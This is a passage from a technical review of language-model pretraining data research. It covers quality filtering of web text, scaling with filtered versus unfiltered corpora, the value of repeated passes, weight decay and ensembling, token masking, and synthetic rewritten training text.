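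| Filters | A (size) | α (size) | B (text) | β (text) | E (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perplexity | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 2. As 1, without offensive pages | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 3. As 2, without garbled text and stray code | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 4. As 3, only pages that rank highly by their links | 1,959 | 0.30 | 210 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 5. As 3, without exact copies | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

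Loss is lower when A, B and E are smaller and α and β are larger, but no filter in the table improved all five. More filtering lowered both B and β, so the text penalty starts lower but shrinks more slowly as the amount of text grows. With the constants for corpora 1 and 5, the penalty at a billion tokens is about half as large for corpus 5, but at 10 trillion tokens the two are nearly equal. A and α also tended to rise and fall together, which had the same offsetting effect. The floor, E, changed without a clear pattern.

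The curves for different corpora therefore cross, so the best corpus for a small model may not be the best for a large one. The ranking of corpora also depends on whether a developer is limited by text, model size or computing power. At the computing budget of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the best number of tokens per parameter differed between corpora by a factor of up to 182.

That figure is less certain than the crossings. Llama 3.1 used about 4,000 times as much computation as the largest possible run in the study, and the constants from these fits become unreliable well before that scale. The crossings are compatible with a more reassuring result from Li and colleagues, who found that the scores of ten filtering methods on smaller models correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.98) with their scores on a 7-billion-parameter model. That comparison covered a 285-fold range of computation, and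 a strong correlation still allows the best few methods to change order.

### When the unfiltered web wins

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which corpus gives the best model when a developer can use as much computation as necessary. Because they could not train on all of Common Crawl, they took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the same 240-trillion-token pool and applied five filters from the DCLM-Baseline process to the sample.

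| Corpus | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | 100% | 670 million |
| Pages with at least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Pages without much repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Pages in English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (all the simple rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (rules, deduplication and classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of several sizes on each corpus, starting at 15 million parameters, and the largest model in the study had 7 billion. They varied the length of training widely, repeating the text where necessary. They scored each model by its average loss on three other corpora: a collection of educational web pages, a collection of machine-written text, and C4. All three are cleaner than the raw web, so the test should, if anything, favour the filters.

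Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any of the first four filtered corpora, and they showed no sign of catching up even after 100 billion tokens. With 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered pool were behind at first but eventually overtook those trained on each of the five filtered corpora, and larger models did so earlier in training. The lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37 nats, came from a model with a billion parameters trained on the unfiltered pool.

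Fourteen million tokens may be too little text for a model of that size, so Mohri and colleagues gave the DCLM-Baseline filter 100 million, about seven times its proportional share. The unfiltered pool still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. The benchmark scores showed roughly the same trends but were much noisier.

The table also shows that the language rule alone removes 72 percent of the unfiltered tokens. Much of the removed text is probably ordinary writing in languages other than English rather than spam.

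### How bad text can help

To test how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds to the pool. One was random strings made from 10,000 invented words. The other was real web documents from outside the pool, with each document's words shuffled.

Random strings and documents with shuffled words both hurt the smallest model. With larger models, the random strings did less harm and the shuffled documents became useful. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with the shuffled documents than with the pool alone. This was true for every amount of shuffled text up to several times the size of the pool. It was not true for the largest amount, eight times the size of the pool, but that model was still improving when training stopped.

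Shuffling destroys grammar but preserves information about which words occur together. A model trained on text where "Paris" often appears near "France" can learn that they are connected, even if the sentences make no sense. The shuffled text's one drawback was that it did not help the model predict the first word of a document, because nothing before that word shows whether the document is shuffled.

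The researchers' explanation is that a large model has enough capacity to handle good and bad text separately, while a small one has to compromise between them. This only works if the model can tell good text from bad. It cannot easily do so when a false statement appears in a well-written article, and a model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the error.

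They also give a simple formula for when filtering helps. It assumes that a model's answer reflects the shares of relevant text that support each possible answer:

gain in nats = −ln(p + (1 − p) × w/r)

Here *p* is the share of the relevant text that gives the right answer, and *r* and *w* are the fractions of the right and wrong text that the filter keeps. If half the relevant text is right and the filter keeps right text twice as often as wrong text, the gain is 0.29 nats. If 95 percent is right, the same filter gives a gain of only 0.03 nats. A filter that removes right text more often than wrong text makes the model worse.

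Mohri and colleagues tested which case applies to the web by having a language model judge whether web documents related to MMLU questions supported or contradicted the right answers. Most did neither, but supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one in all four subjects they tried. If that pattern holds more widely, a filter mainly saves computation rather than keeping a model from learning errors.

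### From a small sample to the whole crawl

Results from 670 million tokens might not hold for 240 trillion. Mohri and colleagues tested this by enlarging the pool to 10 billion tokens, this time comparing it only with RefinedWeb. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token pool before training on the pool gave better results than training on RefinedWeb. It needed three passes over a 2-billion-token pool and ten over the 10-billion-token pool, so a 15-fold larger pool required about 150 times as much training. A model with 80 million parameters trained on the largest pool never outperformed one trained on RefinedWeb.

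Larger models needed fewer passes, so Mohri and colleagues could estimate how much computation would make the whole 240-trillion-token pool better than RefinedWeb. They got about 10^30 FLOP whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the pool. That is roughly 2,000 times the computation of the largest training runs they cite, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. They also cite a forecast of runs of 10^29 FLOP by 2030.

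The agreement between the two methods adds only limited confidence, because they imply very different models. At 10^30 FLOP, the first assumption implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the pool, while the second implies about 170 trillion parameters. Both also extrapolate from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times as large. The projection doesn't support a definite conclusion about DCLM-Baseline, since RefinedWeb was the only filter in the comparison.

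Mohri and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They tested only a few existing filters. They used only dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token, and they did not change the mix of text during training or train the models further afterwards. Small samples contain fewer duplicates than the whole crawl. The crawl predates 2023, so it probably contains little machine-generated text, and newer crawls may be worse. A model trained on everything might also learn some rare falsehoods. They expect filtering to remain important for developers limited by computing power, which at present means all of them.

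### The best share to keep grows with computing power

The two sets of results are consistent because the best choice of data depends on how much computation is available. A developer with only enough computation to train on a small part of the web should choose the best part. With more computation, the developer runs out of the best text and then gains more from adding the next best than from repeating the same pages. A larger model can also learn more from imperfect text.

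The Apple researchers measured this by scoring web pages for their similarity to benchmark questions and keeping the top 3, 10, 30 or 100 percent. They trained models with up to about 10^22 FLOP on text from two pools, and fitted a formula to the best share in each:

- Nemotron-CC, a pool that includes some rewritten text: best share in percent = 0.00004 × C^0.25
- The DCLM pool, after the simple rules: best share in percent = 0.006 × C^0.14

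A tenfold increase in C, the training computation, raises the best share by 78 percent in the first pool and by 38 percent in the second. Extending the formulas gives:

| Computation | Nemotron-CC | DCLM pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 4% | 4% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 22% | 10% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | everything | 33% |
| 10^30 FLOP | everything | 95% |

The last two rows are far outside the range of the experiments, and the researchers warn that the formula may fail as the share approaches 100 percent. The large difference between the pools at 5 × 10^26 FLOP shows that the best share for the largest models is still largely unknown. "Everything" has a narrower meaning here than in Mohri and colleagues' study, because both pools had already gone through other filters.

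Model size seems to matter more than length of training. When the Apple researchers kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and trained it longer, the best share grew much more slowly. This agrees with Mohri and colleagues' finding that their smallest models never benefited from the unfiltered pool.

A similar reversal occurs in models that match images to captions. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) compared an unfiltered pool of 128 million image–caption pairs with the best tenth of it. After 128 million training examples, the selection was ahead by 7.5 points. After about 450 million, or some 35 passes through the selection, the unfiltered pool overtook it. Repetition explains much of that reversal, but the Apple researchers found that the best share to keep grew even when no text was repeated.

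### Whether high-quality text suffices

These results undermine the idea that a fixed stock of high-quality text is enough. A selection can be enough for a particular model and budget, but a developer with a much larger budget needs more text and has to accept lower-scoring text to get it. DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens are plenty for a 7-billion-parameter model, but a trillion-parameter model would need about 20 trillion at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

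A small selection also depends on a large collection. Li and colleagues needed 240 trillion tokens to find 3.8 trillion that met their standard, so the success of filtering is a poor argument that the rest of the web doesn't matter.

However, the same results give some support to the claim that there is no bottleneck. If large models can learn from text that filters now discard, developers have a reserve more than 60 times the size of DCLM-Baseline. They could loosen their filters to use more of it as their budgets grow. But the lowest-quality text in that reserve is worth using only with an enormous budget, so it would do little to relieve a shortage in the next few years.

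### Filters that are tuned to the tests

Much of the evidence for selection consists of benchmark scores, and developers often use the same kind of benchmark to design their filters. According to the Apple researchers, Li and colleagues chose the good examples for their classifier by comparing the benchmark scores that different candidates produced. A filter chosen this way may select text that is useful in general, or text that happens to resemble the tests.

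The Apple researchers built a filter that selected pages similar to the practice questions of ten standard tests. A model trained on this selection matched DCLM-Baseline's scores on those tests with about half the computation. On 39 other benchmarks, the model trained on the filter's selection from the DCLM pool averaged 44.2, the same as a model trained without the filter, while the model trained on DCLM-Baseline's selection averaged 46.3. On Nemotron-CC, the filter raised the average on the other benchmarks from 45.0 to 48.5, but DCLM-Baseline's classifier raised it to 50.4.

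Narrower targets had larger side effects. When the filter selected text similar to HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday situations continue, the model did very well on HellaSwag but scored only 28.7 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. With a filter aimed at all ten tests, the model scored 48.9 percent on MMLU. The researchers had removed from the DCLM pool pages that overlapped with the test questions, so leaked answers do not explain these effects.

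Nait Saada and colleagues found a related problem when they tested whether filtered text helps a model predict the good examples. They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections from a web corpus. As the selections got stricter, accuracy on a test of school science generally rose, but the models' predictions of the good examples improved only up to a point and then got worse. For two of the sets of good examples, the strictest selections led to worse predictions than the whole corpus did.

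The ratio in the classifier's score favours the good examples that are least like the web, and these also tend to resemble benchmark questions. The filter therefore helps a model do well on benchmarks, but higher benchmark scores do not show that the model has learned high-quality writing in general.

Leo Gao found in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) that aggressive filtering made a model worse at a wide range of tasks. Gao suspected that the filter's score was only a rough measure of usefulness, and that selecting too strongly on it did harm. Such filtering is likely to remove good text in dialect or colloquial language. The survey of language models cites evidence that classifiers can do this, and tests written in standard English would not reveal the loss.

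## How far a fixed corpus can be reused

A developer who has used up the text that passes its filters can loosen the filters or train on the same text again. Several passes over a data set are normal in most of machine learning, but developers of large language models long made only one because text was plentiful. Experiments since 2023 show that a few extra passes help nearly as much as new text, and that better training methods get more out of a fixed corpus. They also show that models trained on more unique text perform better, however thoroughly each corpus is reused.

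### What each extra pass is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2025, first released in 2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how the value of text declines with repetition. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on samples of the web corpus C4, for up to 1,500 epochs (complete passes over the sample).

One set of experiments held the model and the total number of tokens it processed fixed, and varied how many of those tokens were unique. The largest model processed 178 billion tokens in every run. When it made four passes over 44 billion unique tokens, its loss on unseen text was 0.5 percent higher than when every token was new. When it made 44 passes over 4 billion unique tokens, the loss began to rise partway through training. A smaller model's average score on 19 language tasks showed no significant drop up to about four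 passes, then declined.

To describe these results, they replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number of effective tokens:

effective tokens = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimates the value of repeated data as U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)) effective tokens, meaning the number of unique tokens that would be equally useful for training. U is the number of unique tokens in the corpus, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant, estimated at about 15, that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. For 10 trillion unique tokens read four times, R is 3, which gives 10 + 10 × 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 37 trillion effective tokens. The model processes 40 trillion tokens, so repetition loses the value of about 3 trillion. With more passes, the effective total approaches a limit of about 16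 times the number of unique tokens.

| Passes over 10 trillion tokens | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Value of the last pass, relative to new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 100% |
| 2 | 20 trillion | 20 trillion | 97% |
| 4 | 40 trillion | 37 trillion | 85% |
| 8 | 80 trillion | 66 trillion | 65% |
| 16 | 160 trillion | 105 trillion | 38% |
| 40 | 400 trillion | 149 trillion | 8% |
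| No limit | No limit | 160 trillion | 0% |

With the refitted Chinchilla constants, raising the number of effective tokens from 10 trillion to 37 trillion lowers the loss by 0.014 nats, and raising it to the ceiling of 160 trillion lowers the loss by 0.023 nats in total. The conversion is rough because the decay constant and the Chinchilla constants come from different experiments.

The formula cannot predict a loss that rises with repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the runs where this happened from their fit, reasoning that a developer can stop training earlier. The 16-fold ceiling therefore depends on the developer stopping before the loss rises.

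The duplicates already in C4 do not seem to explain the results. For a model with 146 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, 59 passes were best with or without further deduplication. Results were similar on OSCAR, a noisier web corpus.

Extra parameters lost value faster than extra passes over the text, so a developer short of text should use additional computation for more passes before building a bigger model. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens and a fixed computing budget, a model with 27 percent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla formula recommended, trained for more passes, reached a lower loss than the recommended model (2.359 nats compared with 2.376).

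Computer code could also replace some of the missing text. In a training run of 84 billion tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the web text with Python programs without lowering the average score on the 19 language tasks. With more code, the score fell quickly. They concluded that a developer could double its data by adding code and then make four passes over the combined data, which would give eight times as many training tokens with little loss in performance. But the supply of code is also limited, and their tasks did not include many of the things people use language models for.

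### Why repetition eventually does harm

A model trained too many times on the same text overfits. It gets better at predicting that text by memorizing it, but worse at predicting new text. In 2025, a group at Stanford University asked how much of this harm comes from the usual training settings.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the best model a developer could train on a fixed corpus with unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens of filtered web text and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They began with a standard recipe, choosing the best number of passes over the data and the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each model. Too many passes raised the loss on unseen text even though the loss on the training text kept falling. Larger models didn't help much. A tenfold increase in parameters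 lowered the loss on unseen text by less than 0.1 nats, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The lowest loss with this recipe was 3.75 nats.

They then increased the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Patterns that recur across many documents keep pushing the relevant parameters away from zero, while a detail from a single document gets less reinforcement and tends to fade. Most developers set weight decay to 0.1. The best setting in these experiments was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value.

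With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes tuned together, larger models always did better. The losses closely followed this formula, with N in billions of parameters:

loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

An extremely large model would therefore approach a loss of 3.43 nats on this corpus. The researchers had to repeat the tuning for each model size, because when they reused the smallest model's best weight decay for the larger ones, the loss no longer fell steadily as the models grew.

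### Averaging several models

A developer with unlimited computation can also train several models instead of one large one. Kim and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters on the same 200 million tokens, varying only the random starting parameters and the order of the text. To predict the next token, they averaged the models' scores for each candidate. Three models combined this way had a lower loss than 3.43 nats, the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

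Averaging helps because the models make different mistakes. The researchers cite Allen-Zhu and Li's theory that a text contains several clues to the right answer and each model tends to learn only some of them, so averaging combines the clues. Averaging also makes some overfitting useful, since each model overfits in its own way. The best settings for a group of models used twice as many passes over the data and half as much weight decay as the best settings for a single model. With these settings, the estimated loss for an unlimited number of models fell from 3.34 to 3.27 nats.

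Finally, the researchers estimated the limit for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size.

| Method, with 200 million unique tokens | Loss in nats | Text the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 (estimated) | 458 million (2.29 times as much) |
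| Unlimited number of models with 300 million parameters | 3.27 (estimated) | |
| Unlimited number and size | 3.17 (estimated) | 1.03 billion (5.17 times as much) |

The figure of 5.17 is uncertain because it relies on an estimated limit of 3.17 nats. To get that limit, the researchers fitted curves to groups of models, extended those curves to infinity, and fitted another curve to the results. They advise readers to take such limits "with a grain of salt". Their best actual result, from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the standard recipe with 3.75 times as much text. This result is stronger evidence because it does not depend on an infinite number of models.

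These savings are also measured against a different baseline from the 16-fold ceiling. Muennighoff and colleagues compared repeated text with a single pass over new text, while the standard recipe in the table already repeats its corpus. Multiplying 16 by 5.17 to get an overall saving would therefore be unjustified.

The lower losses also led to better task scores. The best group of models outperformed the best model from the standard recipe by an average of more than 9 percent on three tests of school science and everyday physics. The researchers chose their methods before looking at these tests, so they could not have tuned the methods to them.

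### A test on mathematical text

The same group also tested reuse on a model that someone might want to improve in practice, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which has 3 billion parameters. They trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text from a collection of 73 billion tokens.

| Further training of Llama 3.2 3B | Average score on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6 |
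| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches, four passes | 35.8 |
| Average of eight models trained that way | 40.6 |
| All 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2 |

Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold improvement in the use of data, but the comparison overstates the benefit of reuse because part of the gain came from smaller batches. A batch is the group of examples that the training program processes before it changes the parameters. Smaller batches alone raised the score by 3.9 points on the small collection. The run with 73 billion tokens still used the original large batches, and it might have scored well above 39.2 with smaller ones.

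Repeating the text four times added 1.3 points, and averaging eight models added another 4.8. Stronger weight decay did not help, perhaps because Llama had already been trained on far more text before the experiment.

### Fitting the gain into one model

Averaging eight models takes about eight times as much computation for every answer. A developer can avoid this by distillation, which is training one model to imitate others. Kim and colleagues generated text with eight models of 300 million parameters and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original corpus. The eight models together had a loss of 3.32 nats, the new model had 3.36, and the best single model trained without distillation had 3.57. The new model therefore kept 83 percent of the gain from averaging.

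The researchers also tried distilling a single model into a new one of the same size. In one comparison, the original model had a loss of 3.71 nats. A new model trained on equal amounts of that model's output and the original corpus reached 3.44, but one trained only on the output reached 4.07.

The model that produced the generated text had trained only on the original 200 million tokens, so the text contained no facts from outside them. The improvement must therefore come from using the corpus more effectively. The result was much worse without the original text, which suggests that the generated text helped with learning from the corpus rather than replacing it.

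### Hiding parts of the text

Changing the text slightly on each pass can also make repetition useful. This probably helps explain why Martin and colleagues' French model was still improving after more than 400 passes. The model learns to fill in hidden words, and the training program hides different ones each time.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this idea on models that predict the next token. They first compared these with diffusion language models, which also learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models did better when both kinds trained many times on the same small corpus. With 257 million parameters, 100 million unique tokens and the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 nats and the next-token model had a loss of 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were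 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds, so the two kinds of model were roughly equal once both had enough protection against overfitting.

They then added random hiding to ordinary training. At each step, the model also had to predict the next token from a copy of the text in which up to half of the earlier tokens were hidden:

training loss = loss on the full text + 0.4 × loss on the text with hidden tokens

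A model that has memorized a passage can often recognise it from a few unusual words. Hiding those words forces the model to rely on patterns that also occur in other texts.

The gain from hiding tokens was greatest in large models, which overfit most easily. The loss fell by only 0.006 nats in a model with 72 million parameters, but by 0.030 nats, from 3.347 to 3.317, in one with 1.4 billion. For corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens, Xu and colleagues estimated that the method helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. For 100 million tokens, they estimated only 1.06 times as much.

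The effect on tasks is less clear. The largest model improved from 45 to 55 percent on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions on which guessing would score 50. On SciQ, a science test, it improved from 57.8 to 60.0 percent. Changes on most of the other tests were smaller.

### Whether new text still lowers the limit

In experiments with four passes over the same text, the fourth pass improved the model almost as much as new pages did, because one pass had not taught it everything in the text. This does not mean new text is redundant, since the new pages improved the model too.

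Xu and colleagues found that one pass over a corpus can leave much of it unlearned. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had a loss of 5.30 nats after one pass over 100 million tokens, and 3.34 after 16 passes with strong weight decay. Much of this difference comes from not training long enough, since one pass over so small a corpus gives a large model little chance to adjust its parameters.

A direct test of redundancy is to reuse corpora of different sizes as thoroughly as possible and compare the results. If the additional text were redundant, the best achievable loss would stay the same. Xu and colleagues did this for corpora of 100 to 400 million tokens, tuning the settings for each combination of corpus and model size. Their fitted curves give these losses:

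| Unique tokens | 72 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters | Estimated limit for an unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.61 | 3.31 | 3.28 |
| 200 million | 3.45 | 3.07 | 2.96 |
| 300 million | 3.38 | 2.96 | 2.84 |
| 400 million | 3.35 | 2.88 | 2.75 |

Four times as much unique text lowered the limit by about half a nat. The limit for 100 million tokens is the least certain, because its curve has a different shape from the others. However, the models with 1.4 billion parameters show the same trend with much less extrapolation. The larger model also gained more from additional text, 0.43 nats compared with 0.27 for the smallest. As in Videau and colleagues' work, model size and the amount of text interact, so the Chinchilla formula fitted these results poorly.

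Kim and colleagues extended the comparison to 1.6 billion unique tokens. For the standard recipe, for strong weight decay, and for strong weight decay with averaging, they fitted curves of the form:

best loss = E + A / D^α

D is the number of unique tokens. The three values of α were between 0.23 and 0.24, and the three values of E between 1.89 and 1.96. With these constants, eight times as much text removes about 39 percent of the loss above E, whichever method is used. Going from 200 million tokens to 1.6 billion lowers the best estimated limit from 3.17 nats to about 2.7, and the standard recipe's loss from 3.75 to about 3.05. Ordinary training on 1.6 billion tokens therefore gives a better model than the best estimated result of endlessly reusing 200 million.

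As corpora grow, the better methods should keep saving about the same proportion of text, because the three curves are so similar. That would help developers, but it would also mean that the better methods do not make new text less useful in relative terms.

These results are strong evidence against redundancy in small samples of the web, but weaker evidence about the corpora that developers use now, because a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is about 9,400 times as large as the largest one in these experiments. A second sample of 200 million tokens covers many subjects absent from the first, whereas a second 15 trillion tokens might overlap much more with the first 15 trillion.

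### When more computation makes the model worse

Strong weight decay works only if a developer knows how strong to make it. Kim et al. and Xu et al. found the best settings by training many versions of each model, which would be far too expensive when training one version costs millions of dollars.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, looked for rules that predict the settings of a large run from small ones. They tested 110 combinations of corpus size, model size and number of passes, and found that the best weight decay was roughly proportional to:

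(unique tokens)^−0.87 × (parameters)^0.40 × (passes)^0.66

Doubling the number of passes raises the best weight decay by 58 percent, and doubling the unique text cuts it by 45 percent. Settings predicted from small runs alone were nearly optimal for a run with 16 times as much computation.

They compared these rules with an earlier recipe by Lovelace and colleagues, who kept the weight decay fixed. On 100 million tokens of web text, the earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, with 10^19 FLOP. Beyond that, more computation made the model worse, because every way of using it increased overfitting. With adjusted settings and averaging, the loss was 3.27 nats at 10^19 FLOP and just under 3.20 at 10^20.

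With adjusted settings alone, the loss still began to rise in the largest runs, though at a higher compute budget than before. It kept falling only when Baron and colleagues also allowed averaging. As computation increases, their method first uses a larger model and more passes over the data, then holds both roughly constant and trains more models.

These findings make some pessimistic results about repetition less convincing. A loss curve that flattens or rises after a certain number of passes may show only that nobody adjusted the weight decay. The estimate that a fortieth pass is almost worthless comes from models trained with conventional settings, so the pass may be worth more with a better method.

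### Repeating only part of a corpus

All these experiments repeated every document the same number of times. In practice, some documents recur more often than others, because copies survive deduplication or because developers repeat their best sources. Uneven repetition can be much more harmful than a few passes over the whole corpus, and it wasted a third of the computation in Chudnovsky and colleagues' worst case.

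The repeated documents in that case made up less than 0.1 percent of the unique text. The model processed about 6.9 billion tokens, and the damage came from about 4.5 million tokens repeated some 155 times.

The harm from repeating data depends on the size of the repeated pool. A model can memorize a very small pool without using much of its capacity, and it memorizes little of a very large pool repeated only a few times. Pools between these extremes do the most harm because they are small enough to memorize, but memorizing them takes up capacity that the model could use for more useful learning. For a model with 34 million parameters, the worst pool was only about 50,000 tokens, repeated roughly 1,400 times. The share of computation wasted rose from 19 percent in that model to 33 percent in the largest.

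Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the effect in a much simpler model, a linear regression given only some of the relevant variables. When the same example appears many times, so do its accidental coincidences, and the regression fits them as if they were a real pattern. This suggests that the problem is not limited to language models.

It is unclear what happens in models of today's size. The researchers fitted a formula in which the most harmful number of repeats falls almost in proportion to the number of parameters. Extrapolated, the formula gives two repeats for a model with about 30 billion parameters and less than one for much larger models, which makes no sense, and the researchers acknowledge that it cannot hold at that scale. They also describe the most harmful pool as growing faster than the computing budget, but in their fit it grows slightly more slowly, with an exponent of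 0.93.

A developer with a small stock of excellent text would be safest not repeating it hundreds of times alongside text that appears only once. The experiments used exact copies, so they do not show whether reworded versions would cause the same harm.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

The better methods need far more computation per token than any developer can supply for a full-sized corpus. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the largest model had seven parameters for every unique token and made eight passes over the data. At that ratio, a model trained on 15 trillion unique tokens would have 105 trillion parameters, and eight passes would take about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. That is about 150 times as much as the largest training runs that Mohri and colleagues cite, and it would produce only one of the models to be averaged.

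The work of Baron and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. By their rule of thumb, a developer should start averaging two models once the computing budget exceeds about 14,000 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of unique tokens. This is 2 × 10^19 FLOP for 100 million tokens, which a small research group can afford, and about 1.5 × 10^29 for 15 trillion. The rule comes from corpora of at most 400 million tokens, so the exact figure for 15 trillion is unreliable, but it suggests that averaging will not be worthwhile for pretraining on the whole web for some years. It could be worthwhile much sooner for a small specialised corpus, such as the mathematical text that improved Llama.

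A few ordinary passes are already feasible. With 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 1.4 trillion parameters on 60 trillion tokens, which is four passes over 15 trillion. Muennighoff and colleagues tested four passes on up to 44 billion unique tokens, so this requires less extrapolation than the other uses of repetition.

Repetition could delay a shortage of text by a few years. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining computation grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by 3 percent. If developers increase model size and text in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, they need twice as much text each year. Four passes, worth 3.7 times the unique text, would cover a little under two years of growth. Even the 16-fold ceiling would cover only four years, and developers would have to use much of their computation on passes from which the model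 learns very little.

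## Whether rewritten or machine-generated text can stand in for new human text

Each repeated pass over a corpus helps a model less, partly because the wording never changes, so the model can memorize the text without learning to use its content. Developers can avoid this with synthetic text, which a language model produces by rewriting the corpus or writing new documents based on it. In experiments, synthetic text improves a model more than another pass over the same pages does, but it usually works best when mixed with human writing. It also cannot supply facts missing from both the corpus and the model that generates it.

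### How a model makes training text

The simplest procedure is rewording, in which the writing model receives a web page and an instruction to rewrite it in clear English, for example in the style of Wikipedia. The model changes the wording and order and drops clutter, but is not supposed to add facts.

Another procedure changes the format, turning a page into questions with answers, a table, a tutorial or a mathematics problem. The facts still come from the page, but the model may also write out what the page only implies. For example, it could use a timetable to write a question about how long a journey takes and show the subtraction that gives the answer.

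The writing model can also compose new documents from a small starting point, called a seed. If the seed is a keyword, nearly all the content comes from what the writing model learned in its own training. If the seed is a passage from an encyclopaedia, the passage provides the facts, and the model adds questions, explanations and reasoning. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that needs no outside knowledge. They train a model on how the documents in a corpus relate to each other, then use it to write many new ones.

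### Rewriting the pages that filters discard

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, tested whether rewriting can salvage web pages that a strict filter would discard. They started with pages that had passed RefinedWeb's simple rules. For each page, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 identified the text's purpose, reasoned about how to achieve it, and wrote an improved version. The researchers then used classifiers to select the best tenth of the originals and the best tenth of the rewrites.

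They trained models of three sizes on 29 billion, 56 billion and 138 billion tokens. There was so little training text that a model trained only on the selected originals went through them four times. The table gives average scores on 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tenth of the original pages | 28.9 | 36.2 | 42.0 |
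| Best tenth of the rewritten pages | 27.0 | 31.7 | not reported |
| Both, in equal amounts | 29.9 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Both, with 60% original text | not reported | 37.5 | not reported |
| Best tenth of twice as many original pages | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.5 |

Rewritten text alone did worse than the originals, but the mixture did better. About 82 percent of the rewritten documents in the mixture came from pages that the filter would have discarded. At 3 billion parameters, most of the gain appeared only after the researchers changed the proportions, so that result is less convincing than the other two.

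Nguyen and colleagues conclude that rewriting can match a doubling of the web text, but doubling it raised the scores by only 0.5 to 0.7 points. The gain may have been small because, as Muennighoff and colleagues found, four passes over the same text are worth nearly as much as new text. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.5 points from rewriting, five times as much as from the extra web pages. Its score on the MMLU exam rose from 32.6 to 44.7 percent with rewriting, compared with 35.6 percent with the doubled web text.

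Some of this gain may come from what Llama learned in its own training. It was trained on over 100 times as much text as the largest model in the experiment. The researchers prompted Llama to fill gaps in the original page, and a comparison of embeddings showed that this guided rewriting changed the page's meaning more than Wikipedia-style rewording did. The meaning changed most for very short pages and pages such as product listings, where Llama had to generate more of the content itself. Llama could also introduce errors, although adding its text improved the trained models' scores on tests of truthfulness.

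### Whether the format or the writer's knowledge matters

A larger writing model doesn't always produce better training text, which suggests that the model's knowledge is not the main source of improvement. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested the effect of size at the AI company Hugging Face. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, usually half web text and half rewritten text, and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. With a prompt that turned pages into mathematics problems, text from a writing model with 1 billion parameters led to a score of 15.3, compared with 14.8 for text from one with 27 billion. Writing models with fewer than a billion parameters produced less useful text.

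The format made more difference. Training on well-filtered educational pages alone gave a score of 11.8. Replacing half of them with tutorials that a small model had written from the same kind of pages raised the score to 14.3. Tables gave 14.8, while Wikipedia-style rewording gave only 13.1. This is good evidence that rearranging content can make it more useful for training, although even a small writing model adds some outside knowledge, since the smallest ones here had been trained on far more text than the models trained on their output.

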